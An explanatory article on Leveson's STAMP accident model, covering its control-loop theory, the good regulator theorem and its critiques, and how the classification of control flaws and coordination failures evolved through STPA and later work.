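# STAMP's classification of control flaws and coordination failures among multiple controllers

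## The control loop and the four conditions for controlling a process

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and expanded it in a book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). According to STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control, meaning that a person, organisation or machine responsible for keeping a system within safe limits failed to do so. The cause may be a broken part, a procedure that no longer fits the plant, or two departments that each left a task to the other. STAMP classifies such causes by where they arise in a control loop, the circuit of commands and information between a process and whoever or whatever controls it. Investigators can use this classification to explain accidents,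 and designers can use it to anticipate them.

Most other accident models describe an accident as a chain of events, typically component failures and human errors, each triggering the next. Leveson objects that somebody has to choose the events and the links between them, and the evidence rarely settles the choice. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. A pilot had asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach and then typed R into the flight management computer, which selected a different radio beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that connect the request with the keystroke, ranging from a hurried captain who skipped the usual check by the other pilot to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each is logically sufficient to explain what happened, but the investigator's choice affects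 the remedy, which could range from retraining pilots to writing to a standards body.

Treating accidents as chains of events also leads engineers to focus on preventing failures, which is not the same as preventing accidents. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish a valve's reliability in isolation, but not its safety, which depends on what surrounds it. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and arises from how the parts interact. If that is right, keeping a system safe means restricting those interactions. Systems theory already used the term "control" for one level of a system restricting the level below.

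### A reactor in which nothing failed

Leveson's example is a batch chemical reactor in England, from an account that Trevor Kletz published in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water into a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and kept both flows as they were. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low while the reaction ran. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

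Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, and a more reliable computer would have frozen the valves just as promptly. The design lacked a *safety constraint*, a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to prevent a hazard. Leveson's constraint is that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever the flow of catalyst starts, so the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Water was flowing in the accident, but too slowly, so this order protects the reactor if "open" means open far enough to carry off the heat. Freezing the plant is then harmless at any point in the sequence, because there is no reaction to cool before the catalyst goes in, and the cooling is already in place afterwards.

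In the same plant, the computer is the *controller*, and the reactor with its condenser is the *controlled process*. The controller sends *control actions*, such as a command to open a valve. *Actuators*, here the valves and whatever moves them, carry out these actions, and *sensors* measure the process and return *feedback*. The controller contains a *control algorithm*, which is the rule for choosing the next control action, and a *process model*. The process model describes how the variables ought to relate to each other, what state the process is in now, and how that state can change. It may contain one or two variables, as a thermostat's does, or a great many, as an air traffic controller's does. It is a mental model in a human controller and part of the program in an automated one. A *control flaw* is a defect anywhere in this loop that can lead to the violation of a safety constraint.

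Every step in the control loop takes time. An actuator may respond late to a command, the process may respond slowly to the actuator, and a sensor may report only at intervals. The controller therefore always works with slightly old information and has to allow for effects that the sensors have not yet reported.

Control loops also form a hierarchy. An operator may supervise the computer, managers supervise the operator, and a regulator supervises the company, so the process one controller acts on is often itself a controller of something lower down. Leveson calls this hierarchy the *safety control structure*. Her general diagram of it runs from the legislature down to the physical process, with one column for developing a system and another for operating it. Laws, standards and procedures pass down as control actions, while inspection results, incident reports and, in the worst case, accidents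 pass up as feedback. The programmers who gave the computer the rule that froze the reactor's valves had received that rule from someone else, so a STAMP analysis would continue up the hierarchy and ask why nobody there had connected the catalyst with the water.

### The four conditions, and what Ashby wrote

Leveson writes that to control a process, a controller must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, be or contain a model of the system, and be able to ascertain the system's state. Her 2011 book calls these the goal, action, model and observability conditions. She credits them to W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of regulation in animals and machines, and cites his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

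Ashby's definitions of regulation and control contain the elements of the four conditions but don't list them. Ashby introduces regulation as a game between a source of disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of the table below, and R, knowing the row, picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and R's goal is to make it *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
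|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. All four conditions are met. R has a target, R's choice of column affects the outcome, R sees D's move, and R can see the table and so knows what each answer will bring about. Ashby then uses a larger table, with five rows and four columns. R can still force *a*, but if the target is *b* and D plays the third row, no column gives *b*. R loses because the action condition fails, even though R still sees D's move and knows the table.

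The match with Leveson's list is looser in other places. Ashby's regulator, R, monitors the disturbance, whereas Leveson's controller monitors the state of the process. R needs to monitor the disturbance only if Ashby's table of outcomes requires it. When a column holds the same outcome in several rows, R can respond to all of those disturbances in the same way. Ashby's extreme example is a tortoise's shell, which blocks bites without any information about the attacker. The conditions about information apply to the opposite kind of defence, that of a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry. Ashby also treats goals separately. A controller, C, sets the target for R, and if R regulates perfectly, C has complete control of the outcome. This is close to STAMP's hierarchy, in which each level imposes constraints on the one below.

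The model condition is the hardest to find in Ashby's 1956 book. In the game, it appears only as a rule that both players can see the table. Leveson's wording, that a controller "must be (or contain) a model", is closer to the title of a later paper by Roger Conant and Ashby, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), which Leveson cites a page later. The list summarizes Ashby fairly for controllers that work by active response, but crediting the 1956 book is better justified for the other three conditions than for the model.

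Each condition corresponds to a part of the control loop, and failure to meet it corresponds to a class of flaw. The first four rows follow the correspondence Leveson gives in the book.

| Condition | Part of the loop | Flaw when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safety constraints and the control algorithm that should enforce them | Nobody identified the hazard, or the algorithm does not enforce the constraint |
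| Action | Commands and actuators | Commands go astray, arrive late or have no effect |
| Model | Process model | The controller issues commands that suit some other state of the process |
| Observability | Sensors and feedback | Feedback is missing, late or false, and the process model drifts from the facts |
| *Not among the four:* coordination | Links between controllers | Commands conflict, or each controller leaves the action to another |

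The first row is a slightly imperfect match, because a controller can have the right goal, a good model, working valves and accurate sensors, and still follow a poor rule, such as one that ignores how long the cooling water takes to build up. The four conditions are necessary for active control but are not claimed to be sufficient.

Coordination needs its own row because the conditions apply to each controller separately. If the plant had used one computer for the catalyst and another for the water, each could have had a goal, a working valve, an accurate model of its own flow and a good sensor on it. The reactor could still have overheated, because the constraint relates the two valves and neither computer would have been assigned to enforce it. Ashby's game has a single regulator, R. If a second regulator joins, its moves act as another disturbance to the first, and each may end up mainly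 counteracting the other.

Extending the model condition so that each controller must also model the others would only partly solve this problem. Leveson has a similar requirement, that a person who supervises an automated controller have a model of the automation as well as one of the process. Such models reduce surprises, but they don't determine who acts. Two operators who understand each other perfectly may both reach for the valve, or both wait, unless something other than their models determines whose job it is.

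### What Conant and Ashby proved

The third condition is the only one of the four with a theorem behind it. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that building a model, which engineers had treated as one way among several to design a regulator, is compulsory. Their set-up has a set S of events in the system, a set R of actions by the regulator, and a set Z of outcomes. A function ψ gives the outcome of each combination, z = ψ(r, s). The events in S occur with fixed probabilities p(s), and a regulator is any rule p(r | s) that assigns probabilities to actions for each event. An optimal regulator is one that makes the entropy of the outcomes,

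H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as it can be. Entropy here measures scatter. In the three-row game, with the rows equally likely, a regulator that always plays α gets *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and H(Z) is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The winning strategy gets *a* every time, and H(Z) is zero.

The proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator responds to some event s sometimes with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, with different outcomes z₁ and z₂. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes p(z₁) and p(z₂) more unequal, would lower the entropy H(Z), so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them leaves H(Z) unchanged. Doing this for every event leaves a regulator with exactly one action per event, a mapping h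 from S to R. This is what Conant and Ashby mean by the simplest optimal regulator, and they count it as a model because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping h".

### Why critics find it weaker than the slogan

The slogan that every controller must contain a model of what it controls overstates Conant and Ashby's theorem. They note that some optimal regulators are not models, though all of these are "unnecessarily complex". One example is a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good actions. The theorem also has no consequences for regulators that are good but not optimal, which include nearly every controller in a real plant.

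The word "model" also means less here than it usually does. A mapping from events to actions is a look-up table, and it need not represent the system in a way that lets someone read off the system's state, as John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). It need not even distinguish one event from another. If a single column of Ashby's table read *a*, *a*, *a*, then always playing that column would be optimal, and the "model" would be a constant. A constant falls far short of the regulator described in the 1970 paper's abstract, which is isomorphic with the system, meaning that it matches the system element for element.

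*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) lists perfect knowledge of the system's state and deterministic mappings as assumptions of Conant and Ashby's theorem, and notes that agents with partial observation and memory violate them. This is the most awkward point for STAMP, because a process model matters to an accident investigator precisely because controllers often cannot see the state of the process and must infer it. Conant and Ashby's regulator may respond to the system's state directly, so their theorem doesn't cover cases in which a controller needs a model to infer that state. They also prefer regulators that sense the cause of trouble over those that wait for an error. A cow's brain, for example, responds to a fall in blood temperature, but ordinarily its skin has registered the cold air first. Many of STAMP's loops run on feedback from the process, and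 Conant and Ashby claim only a weaker kind of modelling for that arrangement.

Measuring success by entropy also means that a regulator can succeed without producing good outcomes, because low entropy only requires outcomes to be constant. In the three-row game, a regulator that forces *c* every time scores as well as one that forces *a*. A controller that overheated the reactor in every batch would score just as well. Conant and Ashby consider defining success by a set of good outcomes instead, as Ashby had done in the game, but choose entropy because it also works where outcomes can only be classified, not measured. As a result, their theorem does not include a goal, although Leveson uses it alongside a goal condition.

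Opinions vary on what remains of the theorem. The blog post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial. The 2025 paper *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* credits Conant and Ashby with inspiring many people but judges their premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026), a critique of claims about machine consciousness, still presents the slogan as what the theorem states. It accepts the slogan entirely and objects only to the step from having a model to being conscious.

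### What newer work proves instead

One repair to the 1970 theorem, by Wentworth, gives the regulator a reason to need a model by adding an information bottleneck, a limit on how much it can carry forward from its observations. Wentworth gives a fairly general condition under which any regulator that is both optimal and minimal must construct an internal model of the system. This is much closer to what people take the 1970 theorem to mean, though it still covers only optimal regulators. Another post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, allows for noise by dropping the requirement that action and event determine the outcome exactly.

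Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, change what it means to have a model so that the claim again holds for every good regulator. At each step, the agent's internal state determines an action, the environment reacts and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer picks a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. For a thermostat, these are the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the combined system never leaves it once inside.

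The model comes from that closed part. Each internal state of the agent occurs there with certain environment states, and this set is treated as what the agent "believes" about its environment while in that state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently, meaning that the belief assigned to the agent's next state contains every environment state that is possible given the previous belief, the agent's action and the sensor reading. It may also contain states that are no longer possible, since the agent is allowed to forget. They also prove the converse, that an agent is a good regulator if its attributed beliefs update in this way and imply at every step that its goal is met. The agent need not be optimal or observe its whole environment. The proofs cover deterministic systems in discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to systems involving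 chance is not obvious. An earlier result by the same four researchers, also from 2025, required a controller that observes the whole process.

A drawback of this version of the theorem is that the model can be trivial. The theorem applies even to a doorstop holding a door open, which has only one internal state and which one may interpret as always believing that the door is somewhere in the good set. It also applies to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, and here the attributed beliefs track something real. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the lesson Conant and Ashby drew for designers, that there is no point in building a regulator without first building a model. They also insist that the beliefs depend as much on the observer's interpretation as on the system, and that another observer might attribute different ones. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph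 Observers* adopts this version instead of the 1970 one.

The new theorem fits STAMP better in at least one respect, because a good set that the system must never leave is very nearly a safety constraint and minimum entropy is not.

### Whether STAMP needs the theorem

Leveson cites Conant and Ashby's theorem for a single sentence, which says that any controller, human or automated, must contain a model of the system it controls. The classification of flaws needs only a weaker claim, that a controller which uses a model of the process to choose its commands will choose unsafe ones when the model is wrong. The 2011 book argues for this without the theorem, on the grounds that a controller can act effectively only if it knows the current state and can estimate what each action would do to it. The evidence comes from accidents such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook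 a spurious signal from the landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines. Neither the argument nor the evidence depends on whether every conceivable regulator has a model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also cites the theorem, for the claim that a decision-maker needs a model with all the features necessary for control, which is reasonable engineering advice with or without the citation.

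STAMP distinguishes the process model from the control algorithm, and treats an error in one as a different flaw from an error in the other. The 1970 theorem does not make this distinction. Its regulator is a mapping h from events to actions, and h cannot be separated into information about the system and a rule for using that information. A proof that good regulators are such mappings therefore cannot show that controllers have process models in STAMP's sense.

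Without the theorem, STAMP cannot guarantee that there is always a process model to find. This matters little for people, since an investigator can ask them what they thought was going on. It matters more for simple machines, because the model may be partly the analyst's own interpretation, much as Virgo and colleagues describe. The reactor's computer followed a rule to leave everything as it was. One analyst could call that a bad control algorithm, while another could say that the rule contained a process model, in which a plant left unchanged stays safe, and that this model was false for a reactor to which catalyst had just been added.

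## How the classification of control flaws is built and how it changed

Two analysts can disagree about whether the reactor's computer followed a bad rule or had a false model, partly because the boundary between those categories is a convention, which Leveson has changed. Leveson first classified control flaws in 2004, in a numbered list. The 2011 book turned the list into a labelled diagram of the control loop, and a 2018 handbook replaced the diagram with instructions for writing scenarios. The loop stayed much the same throughout, but coordination between controllers has a different place in almost every version.

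### The list of 2004

Leveson built the list by going round the control loop and considering what each part could contribute to an accident. The controller may issue inadequate control actions, something may go wrong in their execution, or the feedback may be inadequate or missing. Each possibility became a branch. In slightly simplified wording, the full list is:

- 1 Inadequate enforcement of constraints
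  - 1.1 Unidentified hazards
  - 1.2 Missing, ineffective or inappropriate control actions for hazards that somebody did identify
    - 1.2.1 The control algorithm does not enforce the constraints (flawed from the start, left unchanged when the process changed, or wrongly modified)
    - 1.2.2 The process model is inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect (flawed from the start, wrongly updated, or without allowance for time lags and measurement errors)
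    - 1.2.3 Inadequate coordination among controllers and decision makers, in boundary and overlap areas
- 2 Inadequate execution of control actions
  - 2.1 Communication flaw
  - 2.2 Inadequate actuator operation
  - 2.3 Time lag
- 3 Inadequate or missing feedback
  - 3.1 No provision for it in the system design
  - 3.2 Communication flaw
  - 3.3 Time lag
  - 3.4 Inadequate sensor operation

Boundary areas are the borders between separately controlled processes, and overlap areas are functions that two or more controllers act on at once. Leveson takes both ideas from the psychologist Jacques Leplat, along with *asynchronous evolution*, in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. Asynchronous evolution appears under both 1.2.1 and 1.2.2 because an algorithm and a process model can each become outdated when the process changes.

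The list applies at every level of the safety control structure. For example, when safety engineers work out the constraints for a new design but do not communicate them properly to the designers and testers, Leveson classifies the flaw under branch 2, which also covers a valve that does not respond to a signal.

The classification has no separate branch for component failures. Leveson includes accidents that start with one, but treats the failure as something to explain, perhaps by poor manufacturing controls, wear, neglected maintenance or a disturbance the design did not allow for. A sticking valve would fall under item 2.2, but an analyst who stopped there would learn very little about why it stuck.

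Some of the items overlap. A faulty sensor (3.4) usually causes harm by corrupting a process model (1.2.2), so one fault can be classified under both items. This hardly matters if analysts use the list as a reminder of where to look, but it complicates counting accidents by category.

### Why unidentified hazards have their own number

Items 1.2.1 to 1.2.3 apply only when somebody has identified the hazard. An investigator can then derive the constraint and compare the controller's behaviour with it. If nobody identified the hazard, the people who built and ran the system had no constraint for it. The software may match its specification, the operators may follow their instructions, and the sensors may report every variable that the designers thought important. The investigator then has to look at the hazard analysis, which other people may have done years earlier.

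The explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014 comes close to a pure case. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes how operators were restarting a reactor after a stop to replace its catalyst, and were warming it with ethylbenzene as the procedure required. Operators and designers had ruled out a runaway reaction because they believed the catalyst was inert towards ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted, gas built up, and the reactor exploded. The label still needs some qualification, because the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, though the analysts at Moerdijk had not taken the hazard into account.

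The batch reactor accident in England is harder to classify. The engineers fitted a condenser to the reactor, so they presumably knew it could overheat, but they missed the constraint connecting the catalyst with the water. Leveson's explanation of category 1.1, unidentified hazards, covers hazards "and their related constraints", which would put the accident there. Category 1.2.1 also fits, because the algorithm did not enforce the constraint.

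One could also argue that flaw 1.1 is redundant. Designers are controllers too, and a designer who has missed a hazard has an incomplete model of the plant, which is flaw 1.2.2 in the loop that governs development. Listing it separately is still useful because it prompts investigators to examine that loop. None of the later versions has an equivalent item. Methods that look ahead leave it out because they start from a list of hazards and cannot report a hazard that is missing from that list.

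### The diagram of 2011

In the 2011 book (often dated 2012), Leveson starts from what the controller did. In any accident, either the controller did not enforce the safety constraints, or it gave appropriate control actions and the process did not follow them. A controller fails to enforce the constraints when it omits a necessary action, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon, or gives an unsafe action. Leveson then labels the causes around a diagram of the control loop and groups them into three categories: the operation of the controller, the behaviour of actuators and controlled processes, and communication and coordination among controllers and decision makers.

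Coordination therefore moves from the third level of the list to the first. It was previously listed with algorithms and process models as one of three reasons for inadequate control actions, which fit poorly because controllers with sound algorithms and process models can still be dangerous in combination. Coordination is less prominent in the drawing than in the text. The drawing shows a second controller and a label for conflicting control actions, but none of the numbers (1 to 4) that link it to the text stands for coordination.

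Item 1, unsafe inputs, is new and covers wrong or missing instructions and information from higher controllers. Leveson's example comes from 1994, when US Air Force fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots had instructions to change radio mode for a list of aircraft types that lacked the new anti-jamming equipment. This procedure was reasonable, but the list wrongly omitted the Black Hawks, which also lacked the equipment, so the helicopters could not hear the fighters' broadcasts.

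Feedback no longer has its own branch. Leveson now discusses it as one reason why a process model comes to differ from the process, and she lists the four flaws from branch 3 there almost unchanged. This reduces the double counting of bad sensors and the false models they produce. It also makes feedback look secondary, which is odd because both versions state that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

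The later classification covers the controlled process more explicitly, with labels for component failures, disturbances, and missing inputs such as power. In 2004, Leveson had mentioned the handling of failures and disturbances mainly as part of the controller's job.

A less conspicuous change is in how delays are classified. The 2004 paper says that a controller needs different models to cope with delays in different parts of the loop. The book has nearly the same passage, but places it under control algorithms and replaces "model" with "algorithm". Either version is defensible, because a controller can allow for slow pipes by predicting the flow, which takes a model, or by following a rule to open the valve early. But since Leveson herself put the same flaw in two different classes, other analysts probably won't always agree on where it belongs.

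Leveson also deliberately did not classify the influences on human decisions, calling such a classification "premature at this point". Context strongly affects what people decide, and treating their values and other influences simply as inputs to a controller would oversimplify their role. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an early guide to the hazard analysis method described next, still marked its section on advanced human factors as incomplete.

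### The autobrake and the two kinds of scenario

The next version is part of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on STAMP for identifying how accidents could happen before they do. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps, in which analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and explain how each of these could occur. An *unsafe control action* leads to a hazard in a particular context because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The forms of inadequate control from the 2011 book thus became a separate step.

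The fourth step replaces the classification. Instead of choosing from a list of flaws, analysts write *loss scenarios*, which describe the causal factors that can lead to unsafe control actions and hazards. Each scenario explains either why an unsafe control action would occur or how a proper one could be executed badly or not at all, whether on the way to the process or in the process itself.

The handbook's example is an aircraft's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after landing if the crew has armed it. The controller is the brake system control unit. One unsafe control action occurs when this unit is armed but gives no brake command while the aircraft is rolling along the runway after touchdown. The hazard is that the aircraft does not slow down enough.

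The simplest explanation is that the unit has broken down or lost power. Another is a flaw in its control algorithm. The unit may treat an earlier brake command as successful and not send another, or processing delays may make the command late, which is a separate unsafe control action. The crew's training and procedures are also a control algorithm. The crew should switch the unit off if it misbehaves and indicates a fault, but they may leave it on because the written procedure does not tell them to switch it off.

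The process model may also be wrong. While the anti-skid system is working, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still moving. The unit then registers the aircraft as stopped and gives no brake command. The feedback is correct here, and the error is in inferring the aircraft's speed from wheel speed.

In another scenario, the unit's model still shows the aircraft in the air because the unit has received no touchdown indication. Leveson and Thomas mark this scenario as unfinished because preventing inadequate feedback requires knowing its causes, and they then list several possible ones. The wheels may skim over a wet runway without spinning fast enough, a filter may delay the wheel-speed signal, or a crosswind landing may produce conflicting indications of whether the aircraft is on the ground. The last possible cause, and the only one that involves a broken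 part, is a failure of the speed sensors or the switches that detect ground contact.

For the second kind of scenario, suppose the unit sends the brake command when it should. The actuator may fail, respond too slowly, or never receive the command because of a wiring error. Further along, the hydraulic pressure may be too low, or an earlier command may have put the braking system into an alternate mode that bypasses the unit. The brakes may also come on but have little effect because the wheels are hydroplaning. A faulty hydraulic valve can also apply the brakes during take-off when the unit has sent no command. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas add the possibility, at each stage, of an adversary who fakes the wheel speed, blocks the command or switches the system to the alternate mode.

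The wet runway appears in both kinds of scenario. In the first, it interferes with the feedback, so the unit's model shows the aircraft still in the air and the unit gives no command. In the second, the unit receives the right information and gives the right command, but the water interferes with the braking. A better touchdown signal would solve only the first problem.

### The warning against lists of factors

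According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake at this step is to list individual factors, such as "loss of power" or "wheel speed feedback is delayed", instead of writing scenarios. They say this essentially reduces STPA to a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a traditional technique in which engineers work out what happens if each component fails. Analysts who do this can overlook combinations of factors, as well as factors that lead to a hazard only indirectly. "Wet runway", for example, would be a single entry on such a list even though it covers two different problems.

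An accident described elsewhere in the handbook shows how much a list can miss. A maintenance worker was working on the bomb bay door of a military aircraft and had activated a mechanical interlock to stop it closing. People in the cockpit then issued a command to close the door. The interlock held the door open for several hours. When the worker released the interlock, the command took effect, and the door closed and killed the worker. The interlock had worked as intended, and the command was an ordinary one. A list entry reading "delayed execution" would be correct, but it would lead few people to think of this sequence of events.

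The comparison with FMEA somewhat understates what lists can cover. Delayed feedback need not involve any component failure, so a list that includes it goes beyond an FMEA. Several of the handbook's own autobrake scenarios also consist of a single broken part, such as the failed actuator, which an FMEA would easily find. Writing scenarios requires analysts to state the context and how the cause leads to the hazard. This probably makes combinations easier to notice, but it does not guarantee that analysts will think of them.

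Leveson and Thomas explain in an appendix that they were dissatisfied with the 2011 diagram because it was very abstract and used a single box for human and automated controllers, which hid important differences between them. Their new model separates the two. An automated controller may have models of the process, other controllers and the current operating modes. In some newer systems, it may also have a model of the human, which can include a driver's drowsiness. A human controller has models of the process, the automation, the environment and other controllers.

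The appendix also lists reasons why people's models go wrong, including distraction and overreliance on automation. Leveson and Thomas call this list far from exhaustive and recommend working with a human factors expert. The classification of human context that was premature in 2011 was therefore still missing. They do not want analysts to use even the new model as a checklist, because it is "almost surely incomplete". In a complex system, they consider it hopeless to check whether each potential flaw leads to an unsafe control action. Analysts should instead work backwards from the hazards and unsafe control actions.

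### Where coordination went

Neither kind of scenario has a separate heading for coordination, so coordination problems are spread across the other headings. An unsafe command from another controller counts as an unsafe input, which analysts should already have found when they examined that controller. Mistaken beliefs about what another controller is doing come under process models. Conflicting commands and incorrect priority schemes (the rules that determine which of several commands takes effect) each appear twice, as problems at the actuator and as problems in the process.

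The appendix adds a *supervisory mode*, which identifies who or what is controlling the automation at a given time. It also mentions that the US Federal Aviation Administration divides some decisions about aircraft 50/50 between pilots and airline operations centres. Confusion over who is making such decisions has contributed to accidents.

The rearrangement affects which remedy seems natural. Suppose again that one computer controls the reactor's catalyst and another its cooling water. In the 2004 list, this is clearly item 1.2.3. An analyst using STPA would record an unsafe control action for the catalyst computer, opening its valve when too little water is flowing, and would explain it by a process model that contains no information about the water. STPA can therefore find the problem, but it now looks like a lack of information in one controller, and the natural remedy is a signal from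 the water side. In 2004 it looked like a constraint that nobody was responsible for enforcing, so the natural remedy was to make somebody responsible.

Success also depends on the control structure the analysts drew in the second step. They look for unsafe control actions among the actions in that drawing, so they may miss a task that belongs to no controller. Later extensions of STPA deal with coordination more directly.

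### Thomas's four classes

STPA users liked the fixed format for unsafe control actions, in which every entry names a controller, an action and a context, but found writing scenarios ad hoc by comparison. In response, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a procedure that gives scenarios a fixed format too. The procedure divides the control loop into four segments. For each segment, analysts assume that the input is correct and the output is unsafe, then ask how this could happen.

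Thomas demonstrates the procedure on the Mars Polar Lander, which shut off its engines while still above the surface. The unsafe control action is a command to disable the thrusters while the lander is in the air, and the four classes of scenario are:

1. Controller: the touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air, but the controller gives the command anyway.
2. Feedback: the lander is in the air, but the touchdown input does not indicate this.
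3. Control path: the controller does not give the command, but the thrusters receive it.
4. Process: the thrusters do not receive the command, but shut down all the same.

The accident seems to belong to the second class, since vibration from the unfolding legs caused a false touchdown signal. But Thomas uses the first class to derive a requirement that the real software lacked, which was to prevent engine cut-off unless there is an active landing indication. The false signal was momentary, so this requirement might have saved the lander. An investigator who classified the accident only as a feedback flaw would have missed the requirement.

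Combining the classes with the four ways in which a control action can be unsafe gives sixteen templates. Analysts fill in the relevant ones and look for solutions at that general level. They then refine the scenarios into specific causes and look for solutions again. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes the earlier version of the procedure, in which analysts refined a scenario only if they had not found a solution. To refine a first-class scenario, analysts go through the controller's responsibilities, algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, internal state and other inputs. They stop at the controller's boundary and assign the sources of any bad input to the second class. This rule largely settles where to put a faulty sensor and the false process model it produces, which the 2004 list left open.

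Thomas notes that the four classes were already in the 2018 handbook, and they do match its two kinds of scenario, each of which had two parts. The labels from the 2011 diagram are also still used, as prompts within the classes. Coordination still has no class of its own, though the first and third classes include commands from another controller among the possible causes.

Thomas lists fourteen applications of the procedure since 2016, in fields from nuclear power to software, and reports that every one uncovered loss scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is encouraging, but a second look at a system with any structured method would probably turn up something new, so the relevant comparison is with a second look using the old procedure. Six of the fourteen are also MIT theses, and Thomas is an author of several others. Thomas also lists greater consistency between analysts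 as an advantage, based on observation in practice rather than measurement. The disadvantages are that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer.

### The textbook of 2023 and the paper of 2026

Leveson's textbook *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering* (2023) classifies causes differently, by how widely they apply. In the 2026 paper, Leveson summarizes this classification as three levels. The lowest level contains the events that led directly to the loss. The middle level contains the conditions that produced those events, such as a bad valve design or an operator who did not notice something. The highest level contains systemic factors, such as complacency, production pressure, poor management of change and too much reliance on redundancy. Leveson expects the greatest benefit from removing the systemic factors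 because they recur throughout an organisation or industry, while the events are usually unique to one accident.

At Moerdijk, the rise in pressure belongs to the lowest level. The operators' decision to add heat, because they thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, belongs to the middle level. The failure to test the changed catalyst belongs to the highest level, as poor management of change. Under the 2004 classification, the rise in pressure would count as a consequence of the flaws, the operators' decision as a mistaken process model, and the failure to test as asynchronous evolution.

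The levels supplement the control loop. The 2026 paper still describes the flaws in the loop, but in an unnumbered paragraph. Algorithms or human decisions may be wrong, process models may be wrong from the start or because of bad feedback, and the process, actuators or sensors may have failures or design flaws. The paragraph doesn't mention coordination, but Leveson attaches three management terms to the loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the control actions assigned to it, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. Analysts can use these terms to look for a responsibility that no controller has, or a controller without the authority to meet its responsibility.

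| Version | Form | Main divisions | Place of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, Leveson | Numbered list | Enforcement of constraints; execution; feedback | Item 1.2.3, under control actions |
| 2011, Leveson | Labelled diagram with commentary | Controller; actuators and processes; coordination | One of three main categories |
| 2018, Leveson and Thomas | Instructions for writing scenarios | Why an unsafe control action occurs; why a proper one is not carried out | Spread over inputs, process models, actuators and process |
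| 2024–2025, Thomas | Sentence templates | Controller; feedback; control path; process | A possible cause within the controller and control path classes |
| 2023 and 2026, Leveson | Three levels of cause, with flaws in prose | Events; conditions; systemic factors | No heading, but responsibility and authority attached to each controller |

### What the move from taxonomy to guidance gained and lost

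The versions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Leveson offered the 2004 list for both investigating and preventing accidents. STPA is for prevention, and investigators now have a separate method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). An investigator has to work out what contributed to a known accident, while a designer has to imagine accidents that have not happened. A heading like "inadequate actuator operation" gives the designer little help because it could apply to any system with an actuator.

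The guidance is therefore probably an improvement for designers. An analyst who has written a complete scenario knows when the flaw matters and how it leads to the hazard, and usually has some idea of what to change. There is some evidence that STPA as a whole works well. Leveson reports a comparison at a fertilizer plant between STPA and HAZOP, an established technique in which a team looks for deviations from the intended operating conditions. An expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut a gas supply valve, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team with less than half the people and less than half the time anticipated the causes without knowing about the fire. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covered one plant and one team for each method, and it does not separate the contribution of the scenarios from that of the other three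 steps.

The move from numbered lists of flaws to loss scenarios gave up a stable set of headings. With numbered items, different people can file different accidents under the same heading and count them. A loss scenario is specific to one system, and two good analyses of the same autobrake might not have a sentence in common. Thomas's classes make scenarios somewhat comparable again, but only down to the segment of the control loop. Researchers who want to code incidents by type of flaw still need something like the older lists.

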